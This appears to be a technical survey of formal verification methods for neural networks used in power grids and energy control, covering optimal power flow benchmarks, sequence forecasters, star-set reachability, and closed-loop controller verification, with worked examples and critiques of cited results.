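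The test used a network with 1,000 ReLUs that predicts DC optimal power flow on a 300-bus grid with 68 generator limits. Each load could vary by up to 25% either way. With the limits set at 80% to 110% of their normal values, α,β-CROWN found a violation in about 6 seconds, and Gurobi took 35 to 43 seconds. At 120%, α,β-CROWN proved in 18 seconds that no violation exists, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour. For these loads, the most the network can exceed a generator's normal limit is therefore between 10% and 20%. The speed comparison covers a single network, and α,β-CROWN had the advantage of a powerful graphics processor.

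Network equations such as the power balance need a different treatment because α,β-CROWN could not accept constraints that link the outputs to other grid variables. *GPU-Accelerated Verification* proposes moving these equations into the objective, a step known as dualisation. To bound the smallest margin subject to a balance equation, the solver drops the equation and adds λ times the imbalance to the margin, where λ is an adjustable multiplier. The added term is zero wherever the equation holds, so the new minimum can't be higher than the true one. Every λ therefore gives a valid lower bound, and the solver adjusts λ to raise the bound.

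*GPU-Accelerated Verification* states that dualising involves no relaxation, which is true of linear programs but not of neural networks in general. Consider finding the highest forecast in the two-input example subject to x1 = 0 and x2 = 0. Only one input satisfies both equations, and its forecast is 100 MW, but the tightest upper bound obtainable with any choice of Lagrange multipliers is 110 MW. The bound is still sound, and branching can tighten it.

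The evidence for this second technique is slight. The test used a 4-bus grid and a network with four ReLUs. It checked whether the network's schedules could overload one line after the loss of another. An exact solver confirmed that they could not at any of the line limits tested. The dualised bound, computed without branching, proved this only for the two loosest limits. The technique was not built into α,β-CROWN.

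### Power-flow equations inside the network

The yearly verification competition includes a benchmark called ml4acopf, which tests networks that predict solutions of AC optimal power flow. The file format for properties cannot express sines or cosines, so the designers put the power-flow equations in the network file. Kaulen and colleagues describe this file as having two parts. The first is an ordinary ReLU network that maps active and reactive loads to a predicted solution. The second uses sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids to calculate how far that solution violates the constraints, and outputs the violations. The verifier must prove that these outputs stay below a threshold.

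The benchmark checks power balance at each bus, power limits on the lines, generator limits, and voltage limits. These checks measure only residuals and limit violations, so a prediction could pass all four and still be far from the cheapest solution.

A verifier for ReLU networks cannot branch on the physical model's equations. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) solved this with GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. Like CROWN, GenBaB bounds each curved function with a line above and a line below. It can then split the range of any quantity that enters such a function, including either factor of a product. Splitting a quantity that enters several functions can tighten the bounds on all of them.

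Splitting a ReLU at zero makes each piece exactly linear, but a sine stays curved wherever it is split, so each split narrows the gap between its lower and upper bounding lines without closing it. The best splitting point also depends on the range. For angles from 0° to 90°, if the lower line is the chord and the upper line is the tangent at the midpoint, the area between them is 0.325. Splitting at 45° and drawing new lines on each side reduces the total area to 0.078, and splitting at 50° reduces it to 0.074, because the sine bends more near 90°. GenBaB computes good splitting points in advance for many ranges and stores them in a table, which took just under two minutes per model for networks with sine activations.

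Choosing which quantity to split matters more than choosing where to split it. GenBaB estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound, reusing linear bounds that it stored at the start. Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately on an image classifier with sine activations. Of 100 hard cases, α,β-CROWN proved 4 without branching and 9 with a simple form of branching. GenBaB's estimate raised this to 56, and adding the stored splitting points raised it to 60.

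They also ran GenBaB on the 23 cases in the 2023 version of ml4acopf. A gradient search found a violation in one. The table shows how many of the other 22 each kind of branching could prove.

| Branching | Cases proved |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| ReLUs only, with an older selection rule | 18 |
| ReLUs only, with GenBaB's selection rule | 21 |
| ReLUs, sines, products and other functions | 22 |

Branching on ReLUs settled five of the six additional cases, three of them because of the better selection rule. Splitting the physical equations settled only the sixth. The loads in these cases vary only around a known operating point, where sines and products are nearly linear, so the equations may be harder to bound in general.

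By the 2025 competition, the benchmark had grown to 69 cases, with 22 to 402 input values each. Four tools obtained results under the stricter rule for accepting witnesses.

| Tool | Reported as proved | Violations found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 58 | 5 | 63 |
| SobolBox | 54 | 3 | 57 |
| PyRAT | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| NNV | 17 | 0 | 17 |

SobolBox took second place, but its 54 "proved" cases rest on sampling and are not proofs, so PyRAT was the closest sound competitor.

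α,β-CROWN settled 91% of the cases, but this says more about the verifier than about the safety of the networks. The designers adjusted the load changes and the violation thresholds according to whether a simple gradient search could easily find a violation. A proved case therefore shows that the violation stays below a threshold chosen for the benchmark, which may be looser than a grid operator would accept.

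## Forecasts over many time steps

Most energy forecasting models take a sequence of past measurements as input, and many return a sequence of forecasts. This changes the verification problem because one faulty reading can appear in several inputs, and an error in one hour's forecast can carry over into the next.

### Errors in a sequence of readings

Suppose a load forecaster uses the past 24 hourly loads and issues a new forecast every hour. A wrong meter reading at 9 a.m. then enters the next 24 forecasts, starting at 10 a.m. It may also enter the same forecast twice, as an hourly load and as part of a daily average. An error of 24 MW in one reading shifts that average by 1 MW. An input box that limits the reading and the average separately also contains impossible inputs, in which the average changes but no reading does. The engineer can exclude these with a linear constraint that defines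 the average from the readings.

In *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) distinguish four kinds of noise by where it occurs. Their battery network reads five features over 30 time steps, so the number of uncertain readings depends heavily on the kind of noise.

| Noise | Uncertain readings |
|---|---|
| One feature, one time step | 1 |
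| All features, one time step | 5 |
| One feature, all time steps | 30 |
| All features, all time steps | 150 |

In all four cases each uncertain reading can vary independently, but real sensor faults often follow a pattern. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasters on 96-hour input windows with one simulated fault at a time. The faults included drifts of up to 0.75 standard deviations, single spikes of up to 7.5 standard deviations, sensors frozen at their last valid reading, and gaps of up to half the window. One data set had 65 measurements from a wind turbine. The forecasters sometimes ranked differently by error under faults than on clean data.

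These were tests rather than proofs, but an engineer can turn such faults into input sets. A constant offset adds the same unknown amount to all 96 readings of a sensor, so the set has one free variable instead of the 96 in a box. If a sensor froze at an unknown hour and has not recovered, there are fewer than 100 possible inputs for a given history, and the engineer can run the network on all of them.

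### Star sets

A star set describes a set of inputs by a centre c, some basis vectors v, and linear constraints on the coefficients α:

x = c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm, with C·α ≤ d

For a forecaster, the centre is the measured sequence, each basis vector is a pattern of error, and its coefficient is the size of that error. For example, a basis vector with a 1 at every time step of the faulty sensor describes a constant offset.

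A layer's weighted sums turn the centre c into W·c + b and each basis vector v into W·v, and leave the constraints unchanged. In the two-input example, the full square has centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients α1 and α2 between −1 and 1. The hidden weights turn the basis vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the pre-activations are α1 + α2 and α1 − α2. The shared coefficients preserve the dependence between the two sums, which interval propagation loses.

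At an unstable ReLU, the exact method cuts the star in two at z = 0 and adds one constraint to each part. The approximate method keeps a single star and adds a coefficient for the ReLU's output, limited by the triangle used in linear relaxation. On the full square, the exact method gives 100 to 120 MW and the approximate method gives 100 to 130 MW. *NNV* (2020), which introduces the verification tool of that name, explains that weighted sums and cuts are easier to compute with stars than with general polyhedra, which could also describe these sets.

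### Estimating battery charge from 30 time steps

Pal and colleagues used the approximate method on a convolutional network that estimates a battery's state of charge. The network applies the same weights at successive positions along the input sequence, and they set it up to accept sequences of any length. Its inputs are voltage, current, temperature, average voltage and average current. The training data came from one driving cycle at 25 °C, and the test data from −10 °C.

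An estimate was acceptable if it was within 5% of the true charge. Pal and colleagues checked 100 consecutive estimates and reported two scores. Percentage sample robustness (PR) is the share of estimates whose proved range lies entirely within the acceptable range. Percentage overlap robustness (POR) is the average share of the proved range that lies within the acceptable range. The table gives PR, then POR, in per cent, for noise measured as a percentage of each feature's mean.

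| Uncertain readings | 1% noise | 2.5% noise | 5% noise | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, last step | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0.7 s |
| One feature, all steps | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 21 s |
| All features, last step | 100 / 100 | 0 / 73.87 | 0 / 35.95 | 0.8–0.9 s |
| All features, all steps | 100 / 100 | 0 / 73.87 | 0 / 35.95 | 36–92 s |

At 1% noise, every estimate passed even when all 150 readings were uncertain. The acceptable range is centred on the true charge, so the undisturbed estimates were also within 5% of it, even though the battery was much colder than in training. The single-feature results are weaker evidence than they look because Pal and colleagues tested only one randomly chosen feature.

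A PR of 0 means that the method proved none of the 100 estimates safe, but it does not show that noise could push them all out of range. A POR of 73.87% is a ratio of widths and does not measure how likely each output is, so it cannot be read as meaning that 74% of noise patterns are harmless.

The POR values suggest at what noise level the proofs began to fail. If the proved range extends past the acceptable range on both sides, its width is 1/0.7387 = 1.35 times the acceptable width at 2.5% noise and 2.78 times at 5%, so it roughly doubled when the noise doubled. If the width also shrinks in proportion to the noise, the two widths would be equal at about 1.8% noise, and the proofs probably begin to fail at or below that level.

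Adding noise to the 29 earlier time steps left both scores unchanged to two decimal places. Pal and colleagues suggest that the last time step influences the output most. The identical scores suggest that the earlier readings may hardly matter. If so, faulty earlier readings would do little harm, but the network would get information about the past mainly from the two averages. The noise also lets these averages vary independently of the readings they summarise, so the sets with all features uncertain contain some impossible inputs.

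The extra time steps still made verification about 30 times slower for one feature and 47 to 102 times slower for all five. Pal and colleagues also tested a network that estimates the remaining life of a jet engine from 17 features. With one uncertain reading, only 13 of 100 estimates passed at every noise level, because the network tracked the true values poorly. The earlier readings did matter for this network. With one feature uncertain at all time steps, the number of estimates that passed fell from 13 to 8 as the noise increased. Pal and colleagues left out the case with all features uncertain at all time steps because it took too long to compute.

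### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads one time step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state h, from each step to the next:

h(t) = ReLU( Wx·x(t) + Wh·h(t−1) + b )

Any looseness in the bounds on the hidden state h(t−1) therefore carries over to the bounds on h(t). *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) passes star sets from step to step to preserve the relationships between hidden values. In the worst case, its exact method produces 2^(T·n + p) stars after T steps, for n hidden neurons and p outputs. A forecaster with 10 hidden neurons and one output could need 2²⁴¹ stars after 24 steps, although many of the splits that produce them may never occur. The paper also presents a faster, approximate method.

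Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a common type of recurrent forecaster, are harder to bound because they multiply variables. At each step, gates with values between 0 and 1 control how much of the old memory c to keep and how much new content g to add:

c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·g(t)

The gate f(t) and the memory c(t−1) both depend on the uncertain inputs, so their product is not linear. Suppose f lies between 0 and 1 and c between −1 and 1. At f = 0.5 and c = 0, the product is 0, but the tightest linear relaxation allows any value from −0.5 to 0.5. The largest error above or below the true product is one quarter of the width of f's range times the width of c's range, so halving both widths reduces this error to a quarter of its size.

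Star sets also have this problem. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) relies on the elementwise product of two stars being another star. The exact product generally has curved edges, so a star with linear constraints can enclose it but not represent it exactly. Transformers also multiply variables. They compare time steps by multiplying numbers computed from each, then use the results to weight other numbers.

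In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) measured how sequence length affects certification of recurrent image classifiers. They split the ranges of a few influential neurons when linear bounds failed to certify an input, then tried again. For a plain recurrent network with 64 tanh neurons, this certified 30 of 50 previously failed inputs at 8 steps, but only 4 of 50 at 32 steps. For LSTMs with at most 32 hidden units, it certified 112 of 176 at 2 steps and 42 of 200 at 7 steps. A load forecaster that reads a day of hourly data has 24 steps, more than three times as many as the longest LSTM test.

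Very little of this work concerns energy. No one appears to have published a proof of the output range of a recurrent or transformer forecaster for load, wind or solar power. Chen and colleagues attacked a recurrent building-load forecaster in 2018 but did not verify it. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) evaluates its method on text sentiment classifiers, with changes to one word at a time.

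Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCert*, claim certified forecasts for electricity and solar data, but their forecasting model produces its own certificates along with the forecasts, without a separate verifier. They state a certification rate of at least 92%, but their results list 82.9% for electricity forecasts 192 steps ahead. A utility should ask for an independent check before relying on these certificates.

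### Direct and recursive forecasts

A direct forecaster returns all 24 hourly loads in one pass. The methods for a single output apply to each hour separately, and an error in one hour's forecast cannot affect another's. A recursive forecaster predicts one hour, uses that forecast as the recent load when predicting the next, and continues until it has all 24. Its network can be smaller and can forecast any number of hours ahead, but an error in one hour's forecast enters the inputs for later hours.

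To make the two-input example recursive, let

x2 = (y − 110)/10

This maps a forecast of 100 MW to −1 and one of 120 MW to 1, a narrower scale than the earlier one for measured loads. The forecast always lies between 100 and 120 MW, so x2 never leaves the input set. Suppose the starting load is known exactly and the temperature is uncertain by ±0.05 (±0.5 °C) each hour.

With both ReLUs on, the forecast changes by 20 MW per unit of temperature and does not depend on x2. With one on, it changes by 10 MW per unit of either input. With both off, it does not change. If the previous forecast is wrong by D megawatts, x2 is wrong by D/10, so the largest possible deviation after t hours satisfies

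D(t) ≤ max( 20·0.05, 10·0.05 + 10·D(t−1)/10 ) = max( 1, 0.5 + D(t−1) )

If the deviation starts at zero, it is at most 1 MW in the first hour, 1.5 MW in the second and 12.5 MW in the twenty-fourth. The deviation is measured from the forecast the network would make with the nominal temperatures, not from the actual load.

The bound grows steadily because each hour carries over the whole previous deviation. More generally, if each hour adds a megawatts and carries over a fraction ρ of the previous deviation, then

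D(t) ≤ a + ρ·D(t−1)

With a = 0.5, the bound never exceeds 2.5 MW if ρ = 0.8, but it reaches 196 MW after 24 hours if ρ = 1.2. *LSTM Neural Networks* (2019) studies a related stability property for LSTMs, under which bounded inputs keep the hidden state bounded.

### Verifying all 24 hours together

Unrolling a recursive forecaster means writing out one copy of the network for each hour and connecting each copy's output to the next copy's input. The result is an ordinary network with 24 uncertain temperatures as inputs. For a normal day and a warm day, the table compares the bound from composing single hours with the exact worst case. The nominal x1 is 0 on the normal day and 0.5 on the warm day, with starting loads of 105 MW and 110 MW respectively.

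| Hour | Composed one-hour bound | Exact, normal day | Exact, warm day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 MW | 0.5 MW | 1 MW |
| 2 | 1.5 MW | 1 MW | 1 MW |
| 10 | 5.5 MW | 5 MW | 1 MW |
| 11 | 6 MW | 5.5 MW | 1 MW |
| 24 | 12.5 MW | 5.5 MW | 1 MW |

On the warm day, both ReLUs stay on in every hour. Each forecast is then 100 + 20·x1 and does not depend on the previous one, so old errors disappear. The composed bound assumes the worst-case slopes in each hour, even if the forecast cannot reach the inputs where they occur. Interval propagation gives even looser bounds. For the same warm day, it gives deviations of 1, 3 and 7 MW in the first three hours because the effects of x2 on the two ReLUs no longer cancel.

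On the normal day, the deviation accumulates only until the forecast reaches its minimum of 100 MW. The worst case also requires the temperature error to change sign every hour. If the temperature is 0.5 °C too high all day, the forecast is never off by more than 0.5 MW. An engineer who considers hourly reversals unrealistic can limit how much the error changes between neighbouring hours. This works with the unrolled network because all 24 temperatures are in one problem, but not when each hour is bounded separately.

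The advantage of unrolling depends on what the forecaster feeds back. In this example, the forecaster feeds back one number each hour and the temperature errors are independent, so computing that number's exact range each hour, starting from the actual load, would give the same results as unrolling. If a forecaster feeds back 24 past loads, separate ranges for the loads would include combinations that the network could never produce, and unrolling excludes them.

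Control researchers face the same choice when they predict a system's motion over many steps. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls the hour-by-hour approach "concrete" and the joint approach "symbolic", and names scalability as the main difficulty of the symbolic approach. In the example, unrolling the network over 24 hours raises the number of ReLUs from 2 to 48. A forecaster with 300 ReLUs would need 7,200, which is more than current complete verifiers can usually handle unless most of the ReLUs are stable. On the example's warm day, backward substitution through the unrolled network proves that all 48 are stable, so the solver needs no binary variables. Harder cases can be handled with a compromise, unrolling a few hours at a time. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that covering more steps at once gives tighter bounds but takes more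 computation.

The method in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) lets the user choose this trade-off. It handles recurrent ReLU networks whose output becomes the next input, as in a recursive forecaster. It represents the reachable outputs with sets that contain binary variables, and the user limits how many. It ranks the unstable ReLUs by the area of their relaxation triangles, u·|l|/2, treats those with the largest areas exactly, and relaxes the rest. The result is always sound, and it is exact if the limit allows enough binary variables.

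## Predictors inside a controller

The bounds in the earlier sections describe a network's output, and how much they contribute to the safety of a grid or plant depends on how the network is used. A dispatcher may read the output as a forecast, an optimiser may search over the network as a model of the grid, or the output may be the control action itself. These uses differ mainly in what determines the network's next input.

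| Use of the network | What determines its inputs | What an output bound proves | What safety still requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for a dispatcher | Weather, calendar and past load | The forecast stays in a known range | Reserves that cover the forecast's error |
| Model inside an optimiser | The optimiser's own choices | The estimate stays in a known range | A bound on the model's error wherever the optimiser may search |
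| Controller | The plant, which earlier actions have changed | Each action stays in a known range | A proof that the plant stays within its limits as actions follow one another |

A forecast for a dispatcher needs the least extra work, because it usually has no effect on the weather or the load. The dispatcher can hold reserve for the ordinary forecast error plus the largest change that faulty inputs could cause. But if the utility sets prices from the forecast and customers respond to them, the load depends on the forecast, and the network is part of a control loop.

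### Why an optimiser finds the model's errors

An optimiser compares many options and keeps the one with the best estimated value. Each estimate is the true value plus the model's error, so an option can win because it is good or because the model overestimates its value. Suppose 100 schedules have the same true cost, and the model's cost estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1,000. On average, the schedule with the lowest estimate will look about $2,500 cheaper than it is, even though the model is unbiased over all 100 schedules.

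Many solvers also follow the slope of the model, as gradient ascent does in a search for a witness. In the two-input example, suppose the temperature is normal (x1 = 0) and an operator wants to raise the load to absorb surplus wind power. The operator can shift flexible demand, which changes the recent load x2. The network forecasts 100 + 10·|x2| MW, so the optimiser sets x2 to 1 or −1, where the forecast is 110 MW. According to the reference formula from the section on physical models, the load stays at 100 MW whatever x2 is. The forecast is 5 MW too high on average over all values of x2, but 10 MW too high at the values the optimiser selects, which is the worst-case error for the entire input set.

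A proved worst-case error E limits the damage. Let f be the model, g the true value, x̂ the option that maximises f, and x* the option that maximises g. Then

g(x̂) ≥ f(x̂) − E ≥ f(x*) − E ≥ g(x*) − 2E

The chosen option is therefore at most 2E worse than the best one. For a safety limit g(x) ≤ b, the engineer can make the optimiser satisfy f(x) ≤ b − E instead. An average test error cannot replace E in either case, because the optimiser may choose a point where the error is larger than average.

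### Preventive control for transient stability

Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, put a network inside an optimiser for a 500-bus test grid of western South Carolina. A grid is transiently stable if its generators stay synchronised after a fault, and preventive control reschedules generation in advance so that they will. Simulating a fault can take tens of seconds, whereas the network estimates the outcome in less than 0.01 seconds. It predicts the index

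I = 100 · (360° − δ) / (360° + δ)

where δ is the largest angle that opens up between any two generators. The optimiser finds the cheapest schedule whose estimated index is at least λ. α,β-CROWN then checks a box around that schedule, in which renewable output can vary by 20%, conventional generation by 8% and loads by 10%. If the check fails, the procedure raises λ and solves again. If it succeeds, the procedure tries a lower λ. The table shows four of the seven rounds.

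| Required index λ | Estimated index | Cost | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.26 | $19,035.6 | Violation found |
| 61.88 | 61.87 | $19,037.5 | Violation found |
| 64.69 | 64.69 | $19,102.4 | Proved |
| 63.28 | 63.28 | $19,057.8 | Proved |

Once λ exceeds 61.26, the optimiser stops almost exactly at the limit because extra stability would cost money. The final schedule moves 25.53 MW from one generator to another and costs $22.2 more than the first, an increase of about 0.1%. Su and Zhao simulated hundreds of samples from the box around the first schedule, and the generators lost synchronism in two of them. They found no such cases around the final schedule, but they do not say how many samples they simulated.

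The proof concerns a different network from the one in the optimiser. Su and Zhao trained an estimator, which supplies the index and its slopes to the optimiser, and a classifier, which labels operating points as stable or unstable. α,β-CROWN proves that the classifier's label stays the same throughout the box. The classifier was wrong on 0.85% of cases, and a box that it wrongly labels stable throughout would pass the check. The estimator's average error was 1.86 index points, almost as large as the 2.02-point margin that the procedure added. A guarantee for the grid would also need a bound on the difference between the classifier and the simulation. Su and Zhao trained the networks for a fault chosen in advance, so the proof does not extend to other faults.

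The checks were fast enough to run inside the optimisation. For 1,000 random operating points, with every input varying by up to 5%, each check took 0.2 seconds on average. A gradient search found inputs that changed the label in 63.4% of cases. α-CROWN proved that the label could not change in 29.7%, branching proved the same for another 6.5%, and 0.4% remained undecided. Because the proofs cover only whether the label changes, the proved cases may include points that the classifier labels unstable throughout the input range.

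### Tightening the constraints of a predictive controller

At each step, model predictive control (MPC) uses an optimiser and a model of the plant to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and plans again from new measurements. Pallage proposes an MPC whose model is a gated network of the kind described earlier, written into the optimisation with binary variables. Pallage also suggests using the largest-change bound C(ε) to keep the planned outputs inside a "tube", a band around the plan that leaves room for deviations.

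For input errors of up to ε, a single-step plan has to leave a margin of C(ε) at each end of the acceptable range:

a + C(ε) ≤ f(x) ≤ b − C(ε)

In the two-input example, C(ε) is 20·ε, so an input error of 0.1 lowers an upper limit of 115 MW to 113 MW. If the plan satisfies the 113 MW limit, the network's output at the true input cannot exceed 115 MW.

This reasoning holds only if ε covers every input error and the set used to compute C(ε) contains every state the plan can reach. It also assumes that the network models the plant perfectly. If the network's predictions can be off by up to E, the engineer must subtract E as well. When the plan covers several steps, the margin has to grow along the plan, like the error of a recursive forecast.

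A very large C(ε), such as the values in the millions for some gated networks, would leave no permitted outputs. The use of verification in control appears to be an untested proposal. Pallage presents it as an open direction for research, with no table or plot of results, and the abstract says only that the thesis hints at it.

### A cooling-tower controller at CERN

Model predictive control needs more memory and computing power than many industrial controllers have. One solution is to train a neural network to imitate its decisions and use that network as the controller. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues studied such a network for the towers that cool water for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The controller has to keep the outgoing water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible. It chooses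 between running the fans, letting the water cool by natural draught, and bypassing the tower. It also sets the fan speed. The network studied was a preliminary version not intended for service, with four hidden layers of eight neurons each.

They set out six properties to check:

- some input leads to each operating mode
- some input leads to each of four ranges of fan speed
- with the fans on, their speed stays between 60% and 100%
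- if the fans are on and all temperatures rise, the fans stay on
- the calculation of the mode scores never overflows
- small changes in the inputs do not change the mode

The first two are unusual because the engineer wants the verifier to find an input. If no input leads to a particular mode, the controller can never select that mode, which probably indicates a design error.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues verified the network as it appears in the program for a programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that would run it. This covers errors, such as overflow, that a separate copy of the network would not show. They also tried nnenum, one of the tools in the yearly verification competition. They had to remove the final layer, which turns scores into probabilities, and split the network in two, because nnenum accepted only one output. After the split, nnenum could no longer check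 the fan speed in a given mode, since that property involves both outputs. They also tried α,β-CROWN but failed because of compatibility and reproducibility problems.

The program check uses temperatures with one decimal place. In the published example, one input ranges from 20.0 to 25.0 °C, so it can take 51 values. If all three inputs had ranges this narrow, there would be only 132,651 combinations, and an engineer could run the network on all of them.

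The property statements also need checking. The fourth property, as coded, tests only temperatures above one combination (23.6, 23.0 and 14.1 °C), so it does not establish the rule everywhere. The printed check on fan speed lacks the "NOT" that the other checks contain, so it would require the violation it is meant to exclude.

None of the six properties involves the temperature of the outgoing water. The fan speed may stay within the required 60% to 100% in every case and still be too low on a hot day. To prove that the water temperature stays within its limits, the verifier needs a model of the tower as well as the network.

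### Following the plant and the network together

Closed-loop verification starts from a set of possible plant states and moves it forward in time:

1. Bound the network's output over the current set of states.
2. Bound every state that the plant can pass through before the next control action.
3. Check these states against the limits.
4. Use the states at the end of the interval as the next starting set, and repeat.

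The bounds should preserve the relationship between the state and the action. Suppose the two-input example sets the cooling power of a large district-cooling plant, with x2 fixed at 0. If T is the water temperature in degrees above normal and x1 = T/10, the cooling power is 100 + 2·T MW when T is positive and 100 MW otherwise. Let the heat load be 104 MW, and let each megawatt of missing cooling warm the water by 0.25 °C per step:

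T(t+1) = T(t) + 0.25·(104 − y(t))

The water starts between 2 and 6 °C above normal and must stay below 6.5 °C.

| Step | State and action bounded separately | State and action bounded together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 6 °C | 2 to 6 °C |
| 1 | 0 to 6 °C | 2 to 4 °C |
| 2 | −2 to 7 °C | 2 to 3 °C |
| 3 | −4.5 to 8 °C | 2 to 2.5 °C |

Bounding T and y separately allows the warmest water to receive the least cooling, which never happens under this controller. The computed temperature range therefore grows at every step and exceeds the limit at step 2. Keeping the relation y = 100 + 2·T in the calculation gives the update T(t+1) = 0.5·T(t) + 1, and the range shrinks. The range after one step lies inside the starting range, so the proof holds for every later step.

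### What closed-loop tools can verify

The yearly ARCH-COMP compares tools for this task. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, several of which have more than one instance. CORA represents sets of states with polynomials. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with Taylor models (polynomials with a guaranteed error margin) of the plant. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes (flat-sided sets). The counts below come from each tool's own list of results.

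| Tool | Instances | Proved | Violation shown | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 or 5 | 1 or 2 | 0 |

The immrax result on a benchmark for controlling a rigid body's orientation is uncertain because the results table marks it as violated, but the text describes it as verified. Sasaki and colleagues do not intend the exercise as a ranking, and the tools did not all attempt the same instances.

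The benchmarks include cars, aircraft, pendulums, a drone and a docking spacecraft, but no energy systems. Their networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, yet some benchmarks are still difficult to verify. No tool verified the spacecraft benchmark, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the target. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after each of the four starting ranges was shrunk to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

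The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control steps loosen the bounds. An hourly dispatch controller would take three weeks to reach 500 actions, but a power converter that acts 10,000 times a second would take 0.05 seconds.

On the drone benchmark, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges one hundredth as wide. CORA's time also depended on how the network was trained. For two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle, it took 412 seconds for the one with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on sets of inputs.

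An engineer who verifies a cooling or battery controller also has to model its real update interval, because timing can change the result. In the benchmarks, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action in between, but immrax models it as responding continuously. With continuous response, the single-pendulum controller violated its specification, whereas the other three tools proved it safe with the intended timing.

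The tools ran on the same benchmarks in 2026 as in 2025 and solved essentially the same instances. The main improvement was that JuliaReach became faster, cutting its time on one double-pendulum problem from 40 to 14 minutes.

### Comparing a network with a stable controller

If a slower controller is already known to be stable, the engineer may be able to compare the network with it instead of following the plant step by step. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) takes this approach and tests it on a DC-DC converter, which changes one direct voltage into another. The converter's state consists of a current and a voltage, and the control action is the duty cycle, the fraction of each switching period for which the switch is on.

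The baseline was a robust form of MPC that keeps the converter stable even if something shifts the duty cycle by up to 0.1. A network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons learned to imitate it from 5,000 samples. Schwan and colleagues then computed

γ = max |baseline action − network action| over all permitted states

Both controllers fit into one mixed-integer linear program, because the baseline's action solves an optimisation problem that can be encoded by its KKT conditions, as in the work on optimal power flow. Solving the program gave γ = 0.073. A shift in the duty cycle affects the converter in the same way whether it comes from a disturbance or from the network's imitation error. Since 0.073 is below 0.1, the network keeps the current and voltage within their limits and brings them into a small region around the target. The proof covers every state from which the baseline can find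 a valid plan. Inside the small region, the controller switches to a simple linear rule to settle exactly on the target.

The comparison uses up most of the baseline's tolerance, leaving only 0.027 for real disturbances of the duty cycle, such as switching distortion. The proof also relies on a linearised model of the converter. If an ageing component changes that model, the guarantee holds only when the effect is equivalent to a disturbance within the 0.027 margin.

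The condition γ ≤ 0.1 is sufficient for stability but not necessary. A second network imitated an ordinary MPC without the built-in tolerance, and its action differed from the baseline's by up to 0.24. Schwan and colleagues proved it stable with a more direct test. They used the baseline's optimal objective value at each state to measure how far the converter was from its target, and showed that this value falls at every step under the network's control. This test requires solving a harder, quadratic program. It also gives less information about where the guarantee applies, because the region they could prove stable was very small compared with the outer limit they calculated for it.

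The hardware test used this second network. Running on an inexpensive microcontroller, the network computed each action in at most 27.5 microseconds, well within the 100 available, and the converter settled 2.33 milliseconds after start-up. The test therefore does not confirm the 0.073 result, which applies to the other network.

In further tests, the time to compute γ grew exponentially with the number of layers and neurons. The method also needs a baseline that is provably stable and simple enough to encode. A small converter with a linear model has such a baseline, but for a large AC grid, whose equations are nonlinear, finding one may be harder than training the network.

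## Retraining a model that fails verification

A verifier may fail to prove a limit because its relaxation is loose, because the input set contains impossible inputs, or because the predictor is faulty. Retraining is the right response only in the last case. It can take hours and produces a new network that the old proofs do not cover, so the engineer should find the cause first.

### Finding the cause

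| Cause | Test | What to do if the test confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Loose relaxation | Solve exactly, or split the problem until the bounds give an answer | Keep the predictor and use the tighter bound |
| Input set too wide | Check whether the witness could occur, add the missing constraint and solve again | Keep the predictor and state the constraint with the guarantee |
| Faulty predictor | Run the deployed model on a realistic witness and compare the output with a simulation or with records | Retrain |

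A gradient search is a good first step because it takes little computation. If it finds an input that breaks the limit, no tighter bound can prove that the limit holds. In the two-input example, linear relaxation cannot prove a limit of 125 MW, but the true maximum is 120 MW, so no search will find a violation and the predictor needs no repair. With a limit of 115 MW, the search soon finds 120 MW at (1, 1), and the engineer can check whether that input is realistic without first trying a tighter bound.

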